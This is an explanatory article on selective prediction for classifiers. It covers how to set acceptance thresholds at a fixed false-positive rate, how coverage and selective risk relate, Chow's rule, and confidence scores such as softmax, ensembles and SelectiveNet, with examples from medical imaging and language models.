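# Selective prediction for classifiers: accepting outputs at a fixed false-positive rate

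## What a selective classifier does and which rates describe it

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning classifier leave some inputs unanswered. It is also called "classification with a reject option" or "learning with abstention". An ordinary classifier gives every input one label from a fixed list, even when the input is blurred, unlike anything in its training data, or on the border between two labels. A selective classifier adds a selector, which accepts some of the classifier's outputs and withholds the others. Withheld cases usually go to a person or a stronger model, which is called escalation.

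Chest X-rays are a natural place to try selective classification. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* puts them at around 40% of all diagnostic imaging and estimates that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. It proposes letting software report the normal films with no human input. Reported rates of abnormality in chest films range from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy chests.

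Suppose a hospital has a model that labels each film "normal" or "abnormal" and gives each label a confidence score, which should be higher when the label is more likely to be correct. The score is often the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label. The hospital sets a threshold of, say, 0.95 and issues automatic reports only for films that score at or above it. A film labeled "normal" at 0.98 gets an automatic report, while one labeled "normal" at 0.71 goes to a radiologist. The radiologist spends time on the second film even though its label may well be correct.

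### The pair (f, g)

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined a selective classifier as a pair of functions (f, g). Here f is the ordinary classifier, and f(x) is its label for the input x. The selection function g takes the same input and gives a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the system accepts f(x). The definition therefore allows a selector that tosses a weighted coin. In most applications g is only ever 0 or 1, and it comes from comparing a confidence score s(x) with a threshold τ:

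(f, g)(x) = f(x) if s(x) ≥ τ, and "withhold" otherwise.

Coverage is the average of g(X) over the inputs the system will receive. Selective risk is the average loss on the accepted outputs, E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)], where Y is the true label and ℓ is the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, selective risk is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that both quantities depend on an unknown distribution, so any figure from a test set is an estimate.

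Notation varies between papers. For example, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) uses an uncertainty score, so its selector accepts outputs below the threshold, with everything else unchanged.

A threshold sits outside the model, and the user can move it at any time. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a fast decision model, contrasts this with adding "I don't know" to the list of labels and training the model to choose it, which makes abstention a behaviour of the model. An application can use both. The threshold has a clear advantage when the false-positive rate is fixed. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that sweeping a threshold traces a whole curve of risk against coverage, whereas a given abstention behaviour fixes a single point. The control can still be coarse. *Answer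 or Defer?* (2026) tested vision-language models (models that take both images and text) on slices of brain MRI scans, using the models' own stated confidence as the score. No threshold can separate slices with the same stated confidence, so the selector must accept or reject them as a group.

### Four outcomes and five rates

Every output is either correct or wrong, and the selector either accepts or withholds it. That gives four cells. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* supplies a real set of counts, from a fine-tuned medical vision-language model that classified 1,000 test images:

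| | Accepted | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 960 | 6 | 966 |
| Wrong output | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Total | 982 | 18 | 1,000 |

The selector can be treated as a detector of correct outputs. The 960 correct outputs it accepts are true positives, and the 22 wrong outputs it accepts are false positives. The 12 wrong outputs it rejects are true negatives, and the 6 correct outputs it rejects are false negatives. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) derives all the usual rates from these four counts. The rates differ only in which counts go in the numerator and which in the denominator.

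These rates can differ widely, as a second medical case shows. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a classifier of gastrointestinal images under a shift in image resolution. Accuracy was 68.3% on all images and 85.2% on the most confident quarter. Per 1,000 images, that is about 317 wrong outputs, with about 37 of them among the 250 accepted.

| Rate | Division | Brain MRI | Endoscopy |
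|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy | all correct / all outputs | 96.6% | 68.3% |
| Coverage | accepted / all outputs | 98.2% | 25% |
| True-positive rate | correct and accepted / all correct | 99.4% | about 31% |
| False-positive rate | wrong and accepted / all wrong | 64.7% | about 12% |
| Selective risk | wrong and accepted / all accepted | 2.2% | 14.8% |

The brain MRI selector cut selective risk from 3.4% to 2.2% while withholding fewer than one output in fifty, but it accepted nearly two thirds of the model's 34 errors. A 10% limit on the false-positive rate would have allowed it to accept at most 3. The endoscopy selector rejected almost nine errors in ten, but about one accepted output in seven was still wrong because the underlying classifier made so many mistakes. A reader who knows only the selective risk or only the false-positive rate can therefore badly misjudge a system. Base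 accuracy links the two rates, and the next section shows how to convert between them.

The false-positive rate is also harder to measure than selective risk, because its denominator includes only wrong outputs and a good classifier produces few of them. In the brain MRI study, the 95% interval for the share of errors caught was 21% to 52%, so the interval for the false-positive rate was about 48% to 79%. The interval for selective risk, which had 982 outputs in its denominator, was 1.5% to 3.4%.

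*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015), which uses the same four cells, gives one reason to hold the false-positive rate fixed. Comparing two selectors normally requires deciding how bad withholding an output is relative to an error, which is often hard. But if both selectors accept the same number of wrong outputs from the same classifier, the one that withholds less is better however the two are weighed, provided that withholding is never worse than an error. So at a fixed false-positive rate, the selector with the higher true-positive rate is better.

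### Two meanings of "false positive"

In medicine and in classification generally, a false positive is a negative case that the model labels positive, such as a healthy chest labeled abnormal. The task false-positive rate is the fraction of all truly negative inputs that are false positives. It describes the labels and would be the same without a selector.

In selective prediction, a false positive is a wrong output that the selector accepts, whatever the label. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) defines the false-positive rate as the probability that a misclassified sample is predicted to be correct. But Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, use "false-positives" for any classification with a wrong label. Jaeger and colleagues avoid the confusion by using the subscripts "cl" for class labels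 and "f" for failure detection.

If the model labels a film showing a small tumour "normal" with confidence 0.97 and the hospital's selector accepts the label, the result is a false positive for the selector but a false negative for the task, because the model missed the disease. If the model labels a healthy film "abnormal" with confidence 0.60 and the selector withholds the label, the result is a false positive for the task but not a selector error. When the hospital automates only "normal" reports, as in the UK proposal, every error in an automated report is a missed abnormality, so the task false-positive rate could be zero even if patients with tumours were sent home.

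The endoscopy results come close to this. On the accepted quarter, specificity (the share of healthy cases that the model labels healthy) was 98.5%, so the task false-positive rate was 1.5%. Sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that it labels diseased) was 61.1%. Combined with the overall accuracy, these figures imply that about 35 of the 37 accepted errors per 1,000 images were missed disease.

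Correct outputs are usually the positive class, but some authors use errors instead. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists both options. When errors are the positive class, a "false positive" is a correct output that the system flags as an error, so it helps to check which class a paper calls positive before comparing its numbers with those of other papers.

### What makes an input easy

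A selective classifier answers the inputs that its own model is likely to classify correctly. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* notes that error detection is a different problem for each model, because each has its own correct and incorrect outputs. If a hospital replaces its classifier, the selector has to detect a different set of errors, even on the same medical images.

How hard a task seems to a person can be a poor guide to how often a model gets it wrong. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using the same sentence pairs in 15 languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that when the model gpt-6-luna answered only the half of the items on which it was most confident, 8% of its answers were wrong in English and 29% in Urdu. Someone fluent in Urdu is unlikely to find the Urdu pairs more than three times as hard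 as the English ones.

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a model may fail on an input. The input may be ambiguous, either because the available features do not settle the label or because the model cannot represent the shape of the true boundary. More training data does not fix either problem. The input may also be novel, meaning too unlike the training examples, perhaps because a sensor has broken or conditions have drifted. The reason for the failure affects whether escalation is useful. A radiologist may not help much if an X-ray does not show enough to settle the diagnosis, but may easily read one that the model gets wrong because it came from an unfamiliar machine.

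### From Chow to language models

C.-K. Chow introduced the reject option in 1957. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes a pattern recogniser by its trade-off between errors and rejections and gives an optimum rule, which is essentially to reject an input when its most likely label is not likely enough. Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener, who adopted the term "selective classification" and named the risk-coverage trade-off in 2010, asked what a learner can achieve from a finite sample without that knowledge. They studied the noise-free case, where some candidate classifier is perfect. In this case, a system never errs if it accepts an input only when every candidate that fits the training data agrees on the label. With finitely many candidates, their bound on the share of inputs withheld shrinks in proportion to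 1/m for m training examples. With infinitely many, the guarantee can fail. For linear classifiers, some distributions force any error-free selector to withhold everything. Rabanser and colleagues date the first work on deep networks to 2017, when Geifman and El-Yaniv put a threshold on a network's highest output probability. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces later work from Xin and colleagues, who compared confidence estimators on language tasks in 2021, to current research on large language models. In that research, the answering model is f and its decision to abstain is g.

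### Withholding an answer and returning several

A system can also indicate uncertainty by returning more than one label. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, returns a set of labels for each input, such as "pneumonia or heart failure", and guarantees that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate, say 95%. A set that lists every label would satisfy the guarantee but be useless, so users also want the sets to be small. A selective classifier instead returns either one label or none.

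*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes a way to connect the two by choosing the largest set size that is still useful and withholding the output whenever the set is bigger. With a maximum of one label, the result looks exactly like a selective classifier. However, the 95% guarantee covers all inputs together and does not apply to the accepted ones alone. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 films get a single label and the rest get larger sets. The guarantee permits about 50 films whose set lacks the true label, and all 50 could be among the 200. A quarter of the accepted labels would then be wrong.

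## Choosing the false-positive budget

A user can set a selective classifier's threshold by fixing any one of four things: the penalties for errors and withheld outputs, the selective risk, the coverage, or the false-positive rate. In theory, all four require the same ranking of outputs, from most to least likely to be correct, and only the cutoff differs. In practice, they also differ in what the user must know in advance and in what happens when the classifier's accuracy changes.

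### Costs and Chow's rule

Suppose an accepted error costs C_e, a withheld output costs C_w, and an accepted correct output costs nothing. Write η(x) for the probability that the classifier's label f(x) is correct, given the input x. Accepting the label costs (1 − η(x)) · C_e on average, and withholding it costs C_w. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice when

η(x) ≥ 1 − C_w / C_e.

Chow's rule accepts a label when the expected loss from a possible error is no greater than the loss from withholding the label. No other selector has a lower average loss, because the rule takes the action with the lower expected loss on each input. A hospital that accepts labels with at least a 0.95 chance of being correct is in effect treating a wrong report as 20 times as bad as sending a film to a radiologist. If withholding a label is as bad as an error, the threshold drops to zero and the system answers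 everything.

Chow's rule requires two costs in the same unit and the true probability η(x), and users often lack both. It is hard, for example, to put a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time on one scale. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

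### Selective risk and coverage

One alternative that needs no costs is to minimise the error rate at a given rejection rate, which Chow (1957) considered in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, credit Pietraszek with setting out two such problems in 2005. The user either caps selective risk and maximises coverage, or sets a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk.

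Capping selective risk and fixing coverage are both in current use. *SCOPE* (2026) caps selective risk for language models that judge which of two answers is better, for example at an error rate of 5% among accepted judgments. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant-health classifier with 120 classes, uses validation data to set thresholds for target coverages of 80%, 90%, 95% and 98%. At the 95% setting, the reference model answered 94.88% of the test images and got 99.81% of those right.

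Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. In both, the best classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss. The best selector compares the conditional risk r(x), the expected loss of the label f(x) on the input x, with a threshold. It accepts below the threshold, withholds above it, and may accept with some fixed probability when r(x) equals it. If every error counts as 1, r(x) is 1 − η(x), so the selector ranks inputs as Chow's rule does. The result about selectors also covers a fixed classifier that is not optimal, which is the usual case.

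An optimal selector must accept inputs in order of increasing conditional risk, r(x). If a selector accepts some inputs while withholding equally common ones with lower conditional risk, swapping the two groups lowers selective risk without changing coverage. Because only the order matters, the selector can use any score that ranks the inputs as r(x) does, which Franc and colleagues call a proper uncertainty score.

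The thresholds on r(x) differ. With costs, the threshold is C_w / C_e. With coverage fixed at 80%, it is the value that 80% of inputs fall below. With a cap on selective risk, it is usually higher than the cap, because low-risk outputs bring down the average. Suppose half of the inputs carry a 1% chance of error and half carry 7%. Accepting everything gives a selective risk of 4%, so a 5% cap allows full coverage. Accepting only outputs with at least a 95% chance of being correct would withhold half of them and reduce the selective risk to 1%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) makes the common inference that a threshold of 0.8 on perfectly calibrated confidence keeps the error rate under 0.2. This is correct, but such a threshold can withhold more outputs than that limit requires.

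These proofs assume that the underlying probabilities are known. With a real score, a cap on selective risk may be impossible to meet. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) studied systems that turn questions into database queries. When the score was how often repeated attempts agreed, no threshold met a cap of 20%, 30% or even 40%. With a score that combined GPT-4o's and Claude's estimates and a cap of 30%, the system answered 27% of questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong on held-out data. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) calls this problem a "risk floor". Too many of the outputs with the safest scores are wrong, so a threshold tuned to a strict cap leaves the real error rate well above it.

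### The false-positive rate

A user can meet any false-positive budget by setting a strict enough threshold, since stricter thresholds accept fewer wrong outputs. The goal is to accept as many correct outputs as possible within that budget.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) treats selective prediction as a choice between two hypotheses for each input, that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs the classifier gets right and p_w(x) the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, the best score is the ratio p_c(x) / p_w(x), or any score that ranks inputs in the same order. Heng and Soh fix the share of correct outputs withheld and minimise the share of wrong outputs accepted. Exchanging the two hypotheses fixes the false-positive rate at α instead, and the same ratio then maximises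 the true-positive rate β. The selector accepts inputs with the highest ratio first, because they add the most correct outputs for each wrong one, and stops when the false-positive rate reaches α.

Bayes' theorem ties this ratio to Chow's rule. If a is the base accuracy, then

η(x) / (1 − η(x)) = [a / (1 − a)] · [p_c(x) / p_w(x)].

Since a is the same for every input, sorting inputs by the ratio gives the same order as sorting them by η(x). Every budget therefore corresponds to some threshold in Chow's rule, and so to some ratio of costs, whether or not the user had one in mind.

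### From the budget to coverage and selective risk

Of all outputs, a share a is correct, and the selector accepts a fraction β of it. The other 1 − a is wrong, and the selector accepts a fraction α of that. So

coverage = aβ + (1 − a)α

selective risk = (1 − a)α / [aβ + (1 − a)α].

The formulas match the brain MRI counts in the previous section. With a at 96.6%, β at 99.4% and α at 64.7%, they give a coverage of 98.2% and a selective risk of 2.2%.

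As a typical case, suppose the scores of correct and wrong outputs are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and the mean for correct outputs is 1.5 standard deviations higher. A randomly chosen correct output then outscores a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time. With a 10% budget, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean for wrong outputs. This is 0.22 standard deviations below the mean for correct outputs, so the selector accepts 59% of them. For a budget α, the selector accepts a share β = Φ(1.5 − z) of correct outputs, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and z is the 1 − α quantile of that distribution.

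| Base accuracy a | Budget α | True-positive rate β | Coverage | Selective risk | Implied C_e / C_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 44% | 29% | 7.0% | 7 |
| 60% | 10% | 59% | 39% | 10.2% | 4 |
| 60% | 20% | 74% | 53% | 15.2% | 3 |
| 80% | 5% | 44% | 36% | 2.7% | 16 |
| 80% | 10% | 59% | 49% | 4.1% | 10 |
| 80% | 20% | 74% | 64% | 6.3% | 6 |
| 95% | 5% | 44% | 42% | 0.6% | 74 |
| 95% | 10% | 59% | 56% | 0.9% | 43 |
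| 95% | 20% | 74% | 72% | 1.4% | 23 |

The last column is the cost of an error, measured in withheld outputs, at which Chow's rule would choose the same threshold.

Base accuracy affects selective risk more than score quality here. At a 10% budget, raising accuracy from 60% to 95% cuts selective risk from 10.2% to 0.9%. With accuracy held at 80%, increasing the separation of the scores from 1 to 2 standard deviations cuts it only from 6.0% to 3.2%. The better score mainly improves coverage, which rises from 33% to 63%.

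### Does the budget protect the accepted outputs?

The main objection to fixing the false-positive rate is that selective risk also depends on base accuracy, as the endoscopy example in the previous section showed.

The effect is stronger with weaker classifiers. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Exomiser, a tool that clinicians use to rank genes that may explain a patient's symptoms, on 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases. Its top candidate was right in 13.3% of cases. When they accepted only the 10% of cases with the widest gap between the two leading candidates, accuracy on the accepted cases was 29.0%. By the formulas above, that selector accepts about 8% of the wrong outputs, which is within a 10% false-positive budget, but 71% of the outputs it accepts are wrong.

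A selector can meet the budget without distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. Accepting one output in ten at random satisfies a 10% budget but leaves selective risk unchanged.

α and β do not depend on how common errors are. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, make the same point about a related problem, where a false positive is an accepted input of a kind absent from the training data. Their optimal selector under a capped false-positive rate does not depend on how frequent such inputs are, which helps when the frequency is unknown. When it is known, they suggest that capping the share of such inputs among those accepted may be more suitable. They also require a minimum true-positive rate, which rules out the random selector.

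Suppose a hospital validates a selector where the classifier is 80% accurate, and a second hospital installs it where accuracy is 60%. If the score distributions for correct and wrong outputs stay the same, and only the proportions change, the selector still meets its 10% false-positive budget. Selective risk rises from 4.1% to 10.2%, however, so a guarantee that at most 5% of accepted reports are wrong fails at the second hospital even with the same selector. The false-positive budget is still useful there because it limits accepted errors to a tenth of those the classifier would have issued on its own.

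But the second hospital may well be unhappy with it. The budget now implies that one error is as bad as 4 withheld outputs, down from 10, although a missed tumour is just as harmful there. If the harms of errors and withheld outputs stay the same, lower accuracy calls for a stricter budget. The reply is therefore right about the selector but not about the reports. A supplier can reasonably certify one false-positive rate for many sites, provided that each site works out its selective risk from its own accuracy. If accuracy is uncertain, the cautious choice is to use the lowest plausible value.

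### Working back from a tolerated selective risk

Many users will find it easier to say how many accepted outputs may be wrong. If r is the highest selective risk they will tolerate, rearranging the formula gives

α = β · [a / (1 − a)] · [r / (1 − r)].

This does not give α at once, because β changes with it. The user has to go along the selector's own curve of β against α and find the largest α that does not exceed the right-hand side. For the normally distributed scores above, the answers are:

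| Base accuracy a | Budget for r = 5% | Coverage | Budget for r = 1% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.6% | 21% | 0.07% | 3% |
| 80% | 14% | 56% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 95% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 60% |

A classifier that is 95% accurate already meets a 5% error target with no selector, so the budget is 100%. At 60% accuracy, the same target needs a budget of 2.6%. If the user knows only that accuracy is between 60% and 80%, 2.6% is the safe choice, but if accuracy turns out to be 80%, the selector accepts about 27% of outputs when it could have accepted 56%.

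The formula also explains why selective risk has a floor. The risk depends on the selector only through the ratio β / α, so tightening the threshold lowers the risk as long as correct outputs drop out more slowly than wrong ones. Once the remaining wrong outputs score as high as the correct ones, the ratio stops growing, and a smaller budget reduces the number of answers without lowering the risk.

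### When 5%, 10% or 20% is defensible

At 80% base accuracy, a 20% budget suits a user for whom one error is about as bad as six withheld outputs. Sorting documents into folders might be such a case, since somebody will open a misfiled document later and notice. A 10% budget suits a ratio of about ten to one, and a 5% budget about sixteen to one. With a 95% accurate classifier, even a 20% budget leaves only 1.4% of accepted outputs wrong, so a budget that sounds loose may be quite strict in practice. With a 60% accurate classifier, a 20% budget is hard to defend if nobody will check the outputs.

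The number of accepted errors also grows with volume, since N outputs produce N(1 − a)α of them. At 80% accuracy and a 10% budget, a clinic with 100 cases a week accepts two errors a week. A service that handles a million requests a day accepts 20,000 a day, which may be more than it can tolerate.

A budget below 1% is necessary when errors are very harmful or the tolerated selective risk is far below the classifier's own error rate. At 80% accuracy, a 1% budget corresponds to treating an error as about 44 times as bad as a withheld output, and a selective risk of 1% requires a budget of 0.7%. With the scores used here, even a 1% budget accepts only 20% of the correct outputs. It is also hard to check, because a hundred wrong outputs will contain only one accepted error on average.

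Some calls for rates below 1% concern the task false-positive rate, which is different from the rate being budgeted here. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) studied language models as detectors of unsafe text and of hallucinations, meaning answers that the supplied documents do not support. It argues that such detectors often need false-positive rates under 1%, where a false positive is a safe text or a faithful answer that the detector flags. The limit is strict because a detector with a 10% false-positive rate would block a tenth of legitimate requests.

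One fine-tuned safety classifier that wrote out its reasoning before deciding caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at its default setting and flagged 15.3% of safe ones. At a stricter threshold that flagged at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 13.8% of unsafe ones. The same model without written reasoning caught 40.0% at that limit, even though its overall accuracy was lower.

The hallucination detector can serve as a selector for the model that wrote the answers, with its false positives becoming the selector's false negatives and vice versa. A flagged faithful answer is a correct output withheld, so a 1% limit on such flags means that β must be at least 99%. A missed hallucination is a wrong output accepted. At the default setting, the detector flagged 17.3% of faithful answers and caught 82.9% of hallucinations, so β is about 83% and α is about 17%, within the usual range of budgets. The 1% limit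 is very strict about withholding good answers, but at that limit the detector caught only 35.4% of hallucinations. This raises α to about 65%, which is very loose for people who rely on the accepted answers.

### What the classifier can supply

Before comparing scores or budgets, the user can check whether the target is possible at all. A selector cannot accept more correct outputs than the classifier produced. If the classifier is right on a share a of cases and the selector accepts a share c, then the accuracy of the accepted outputs is at most

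min(1, a / c).

Rabanser explains the shape of this limit, the oracle ceiling, by imagining a perfect selector that accepts all the correct outputs first. Accuracy stays at 100% until coverage reaches a, the fraction of outputs that are correct. After that, only wrong outputs are left, so each further acceptance lowers accuracy. A classifier therefore needs a ≥ t · c to reach accuracy t at coverage c.

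A false-positive budget α limits coverage to at most a + (1 − a)α, because the true-positive rate β cannot exceed 1. At 80% accuracy and a 10% budget, the limit is 82%. A hospital that wants to automate 90% of its reports with that classifier would have to accept at least half of the classifier's errors, whichever selector it used.

Jiang and colleagues used the test on the ultra-rare diseases. Eight small language models that a hospital could run on its own machines put the right disease first in at most 4.6% of cases. Even if the hospital wanted answers on only 10% of patients, a perfect selector could not get accuracy above 46%, so none of the models could reach a 50% target. Recalibrating the confidence scores cannot help because it does not create correct answers. The remaining options are a more accurate model, a lower target, or a longer list of suggestions. When success meant having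 the right disease anywhere in the top five, the test ruled out only four of the eight models. Larger models from the DeepSeek-V4 family were right in 15.8% to 22.4% of cases and passed at the original 50% target.

Exomiser passes the test, since its 13.3% is well above the 5% required for half of the accepted answers to be right at 10% coverage, but its best selector reached only 29.0%. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from the ceiling the selective classification gap and bound it by a sum of five terms. These cover inputs too ambiguous for anyone to predict from the input alone whether the label will be right, a model too limited to learn the best rule, a score that ranks some wrong outputs above correct ones, noise from small samples, and flawed training or changed data. In the 80% accuracy, 10% budget row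 of the first table, coverage is 49%, so the ceiling is 100% and the entire 4.1% selective risk belongs to the gap. A better confidence score can remove the part that comes from bad ranking.

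## Confidence scores that separate correct outputs from wrong ones

A selector's performance is limited by how well its confidence score ranks the classifier's correct outputs above its wrong ones. The common scores differ in how much compute they need and in which errors they miss.

### The largest softmax probability

Most neural classifiers come with a score already. For each label j the network computes a number z_j, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

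p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

The classifier picks the label with the largest p_j, and that value is also the confidence score, so the score needs no extra computation. Rabanser and Papernot use this score as their baseline because Jaeger and colleagues found it hard to beat in a large comparison.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12 and 9 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −1, so an input that fits no label well can still score highly if it fits one label slightly less badly than the others. The score is also computed from the logits alone, so two inputs with the same logits get the same score even if the network's internal features show that one of them is unlike anything in the training data.

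How well a confidence score separates correct outputs from wrong ones also depends on which output it describes. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that identifies molecules from mass spectra. A network predicts 4,096 yes-or-no features of the molecule, and the system then ranks candidate molecules from a database by their similarity to the prediction. Uncertainty about the features poorly predicted whether the top-ranked molecule was correct, which makes sense because a system can be unsure of many features while only one candidate comes close to fitting. Uncertainty about the ranking worked best, and the probability of the top candidate was a strong alternative that takes little compute. Feature-level uncertainty did best when the goal was to predict the features themselves.

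### Why rescaling a score changes little

Suppose a user replaces every score s with h(s), where h is strictly increasing, and moves the threshold from τ to h(τ). The same outputs pass, so coverage at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't change.

Selection requires a score that ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, which is different from calibration. A score is calibrated if it matches the fraction of outputs that are correct, so that 90% of the outputs with a score of 0.9 are correct. If a classifier is 80% accurate, giving every output a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but useless for selection, because it ranks all outputs equally. Dividing a good score by ten ruins its calibration but preserves the ranking, so the selector can accept the same outputs by dividing its threshold by ten.

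Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a trained network, divides all logits by a number T that the user fits on held-out data. With two labels, the largest probability becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the distance between the two logits. This rises with d at any temperature, so outputs keep their order. With more labels it becomes

s_T = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j/T)),

where the sum runs over the labels the classifier did not choose and d_j is the distance from the top logit to that of label j. The order can now change, as Rabanser and Papernot show with an example of two outputs and three labels:

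| | Distances to the top logit | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 1 and 1 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Output B | 0.1 and 3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

A higher temperature gives more weight to labels that scored some way below the top label. Output A has two such labels, so its confidence falls more than that of output B, whose second label already scored almost as high as its first.

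Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two scores can be equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weaker than it looks, because two outputs that swap at T = 1.4 are still swapped at T = 2 unless their scores cross again. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs cross anywhere between 1 and the fitted temperature. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved the calibration of three networks and left the accuracy of accepted outputs largely unchanged.

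Earlier studies disagreed about whether calibration helps selection. Zhu and colleagues argued in 2022 that it can make selectors worse, while Galil and colleagues found in 2023, across 523 ImageNet classifiers, that temperature scaling can improve them. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the disagreement to the type of calibration, since the effect depends on how a method changes the ranking. Both findings can therefore be true. ImageNet classifiers usually have 1,000 labels, so temperature scaling can reorder their outputs. Calibrating a network during training changes the classifier itself, which may improve or worsen its ranking.

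Some calibration methods clearly make confidence scores worse at ranking correct outputs above wrong ones. Histogram binning sorts scores into a few bins and gives every output in a bin the same value. This never reverses the order of two outputs, but it creates ties, and the selector can only choose at random among tied outputs. Rabanser and Papernot cite work by Le-Coz and colleagues (2024) in which both histogram binning and vector scaling consistently worsened the ranking. Vector scaling adjusts each label's logit separately.

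### Disagreement between models

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design that start training from different random values. The user averages their probabilities and takes the largest average as the score, or measures how much the members disagree. The usual measure of doubt is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_j log p_j, which is zero when one label has all the probability. For an ensemble,

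entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement.

Suppose two networks each give "normal" and "abnormal" a probability of 50%. The average is 50%, and the disagreement is zero because the two predictions are identical. If one network instead gives "normal" a probability of 100% and the other gives "abnormal" 100%, the average is still 50%, but all of its entropy comes from disagreement. Either of these networks alone would have given its label the highest possible score.

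Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. Rabanser and colleagues avoid the extra training by using checkpoints, which are copies of a single network saved at different points in its training. They treat an output as doubtful if the checkpoints gave the input different labels. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one finished network. It runs the network many times on the same input, with randomly chosen units switched off each time, and measures how much the results vary.

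None of these methods can detect an error that every member makes, and networks trained on the same data often share their errors. Disagreement on its own may also be a weak score. In the molecule study, Jürgens and colleagues found that disagreement did not improve selection, whereas the total entropy of the candidate ranking was the best score overall. On CIFAR-100, averaging five networks improved selection more than any other method Rabanser and Papernot tried.

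### SelectiveNet

A network that will answer only 70% of its inputs has no need to spend capacity on the hardest 30%. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, therefore trained the selector and the classifier together. Their network has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head gives the label f(x), and the selection head gives a number g(x) between 0 and 1. An auxiliary head also predicts the label, but only during training. For a target coverage c, the loss for the prediction and selection heads is

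L = Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) · g(x_i) / Σ g(x_i) + λ · max(0, c − ĉ)²,

where ĉ is the average of g(x_i) over the training examples. The fraction is the selective risk. Training lowers it by reducing g on examples that the network gets wrong, and the penalty stops it from reducing g everywhere. With their setting of λ = 32 and a target of 80%, an average g of 0.7 adds 32 × 0.1² = 0.32 to the loss, while an average above 0.8 adds nothing.

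The full training loss is the average of L and the auxiliary head's ordinary loss on all examples. Without the auxiliary head, the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the training set before learning useful features, and would overfit to the wrong examples.

The coverage constraint holds only roughly on new data. A network trained for 75% coverage accepted 80.2% of test images when the selector accepted every g(x) above 0.5. Geifman and El-Yaniv corrected this by choosing a new threshold for g on unlabeled images. They then compared the error rates of accepted outputs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

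| Coverage | Largest softmax probability | Monte Carlo dropout, 100 runs | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.58% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 1.08% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.43% | 0.32% |

Confidence scores from a hundred forward passes with dropout separated correct outputs from wrong ones no better than the softmax score from one ordinary pass. The ordinary network misclassified 6.79% of all images. At 80% coverage, its softmax selector accepted about 12% of these errors (the false-positive rate) and about 85% of the correct outputs (the true-positive rate). SelectiveNet accepted 18% fewer errors at that coverage but needed a separately trained network for each target coverage.

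Later work has questioned where this gain comes from. *Towards Better Selective Classification* suggests that methods with a separate selection head do well because they train a better classifier, and reports better results from using that classifier's own scores to select. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), which compared 18 methods, contains a direct test. On one of its datasets, at a target coverage of 80%, the error rate was 9.8% for an ordinary network with the softmax score, 8.5% for SelectiveNet, and 8.6% for SelectiveNet with the softmax score in place of its selection head. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.6 points, so replacing the selection head made no visible difference.

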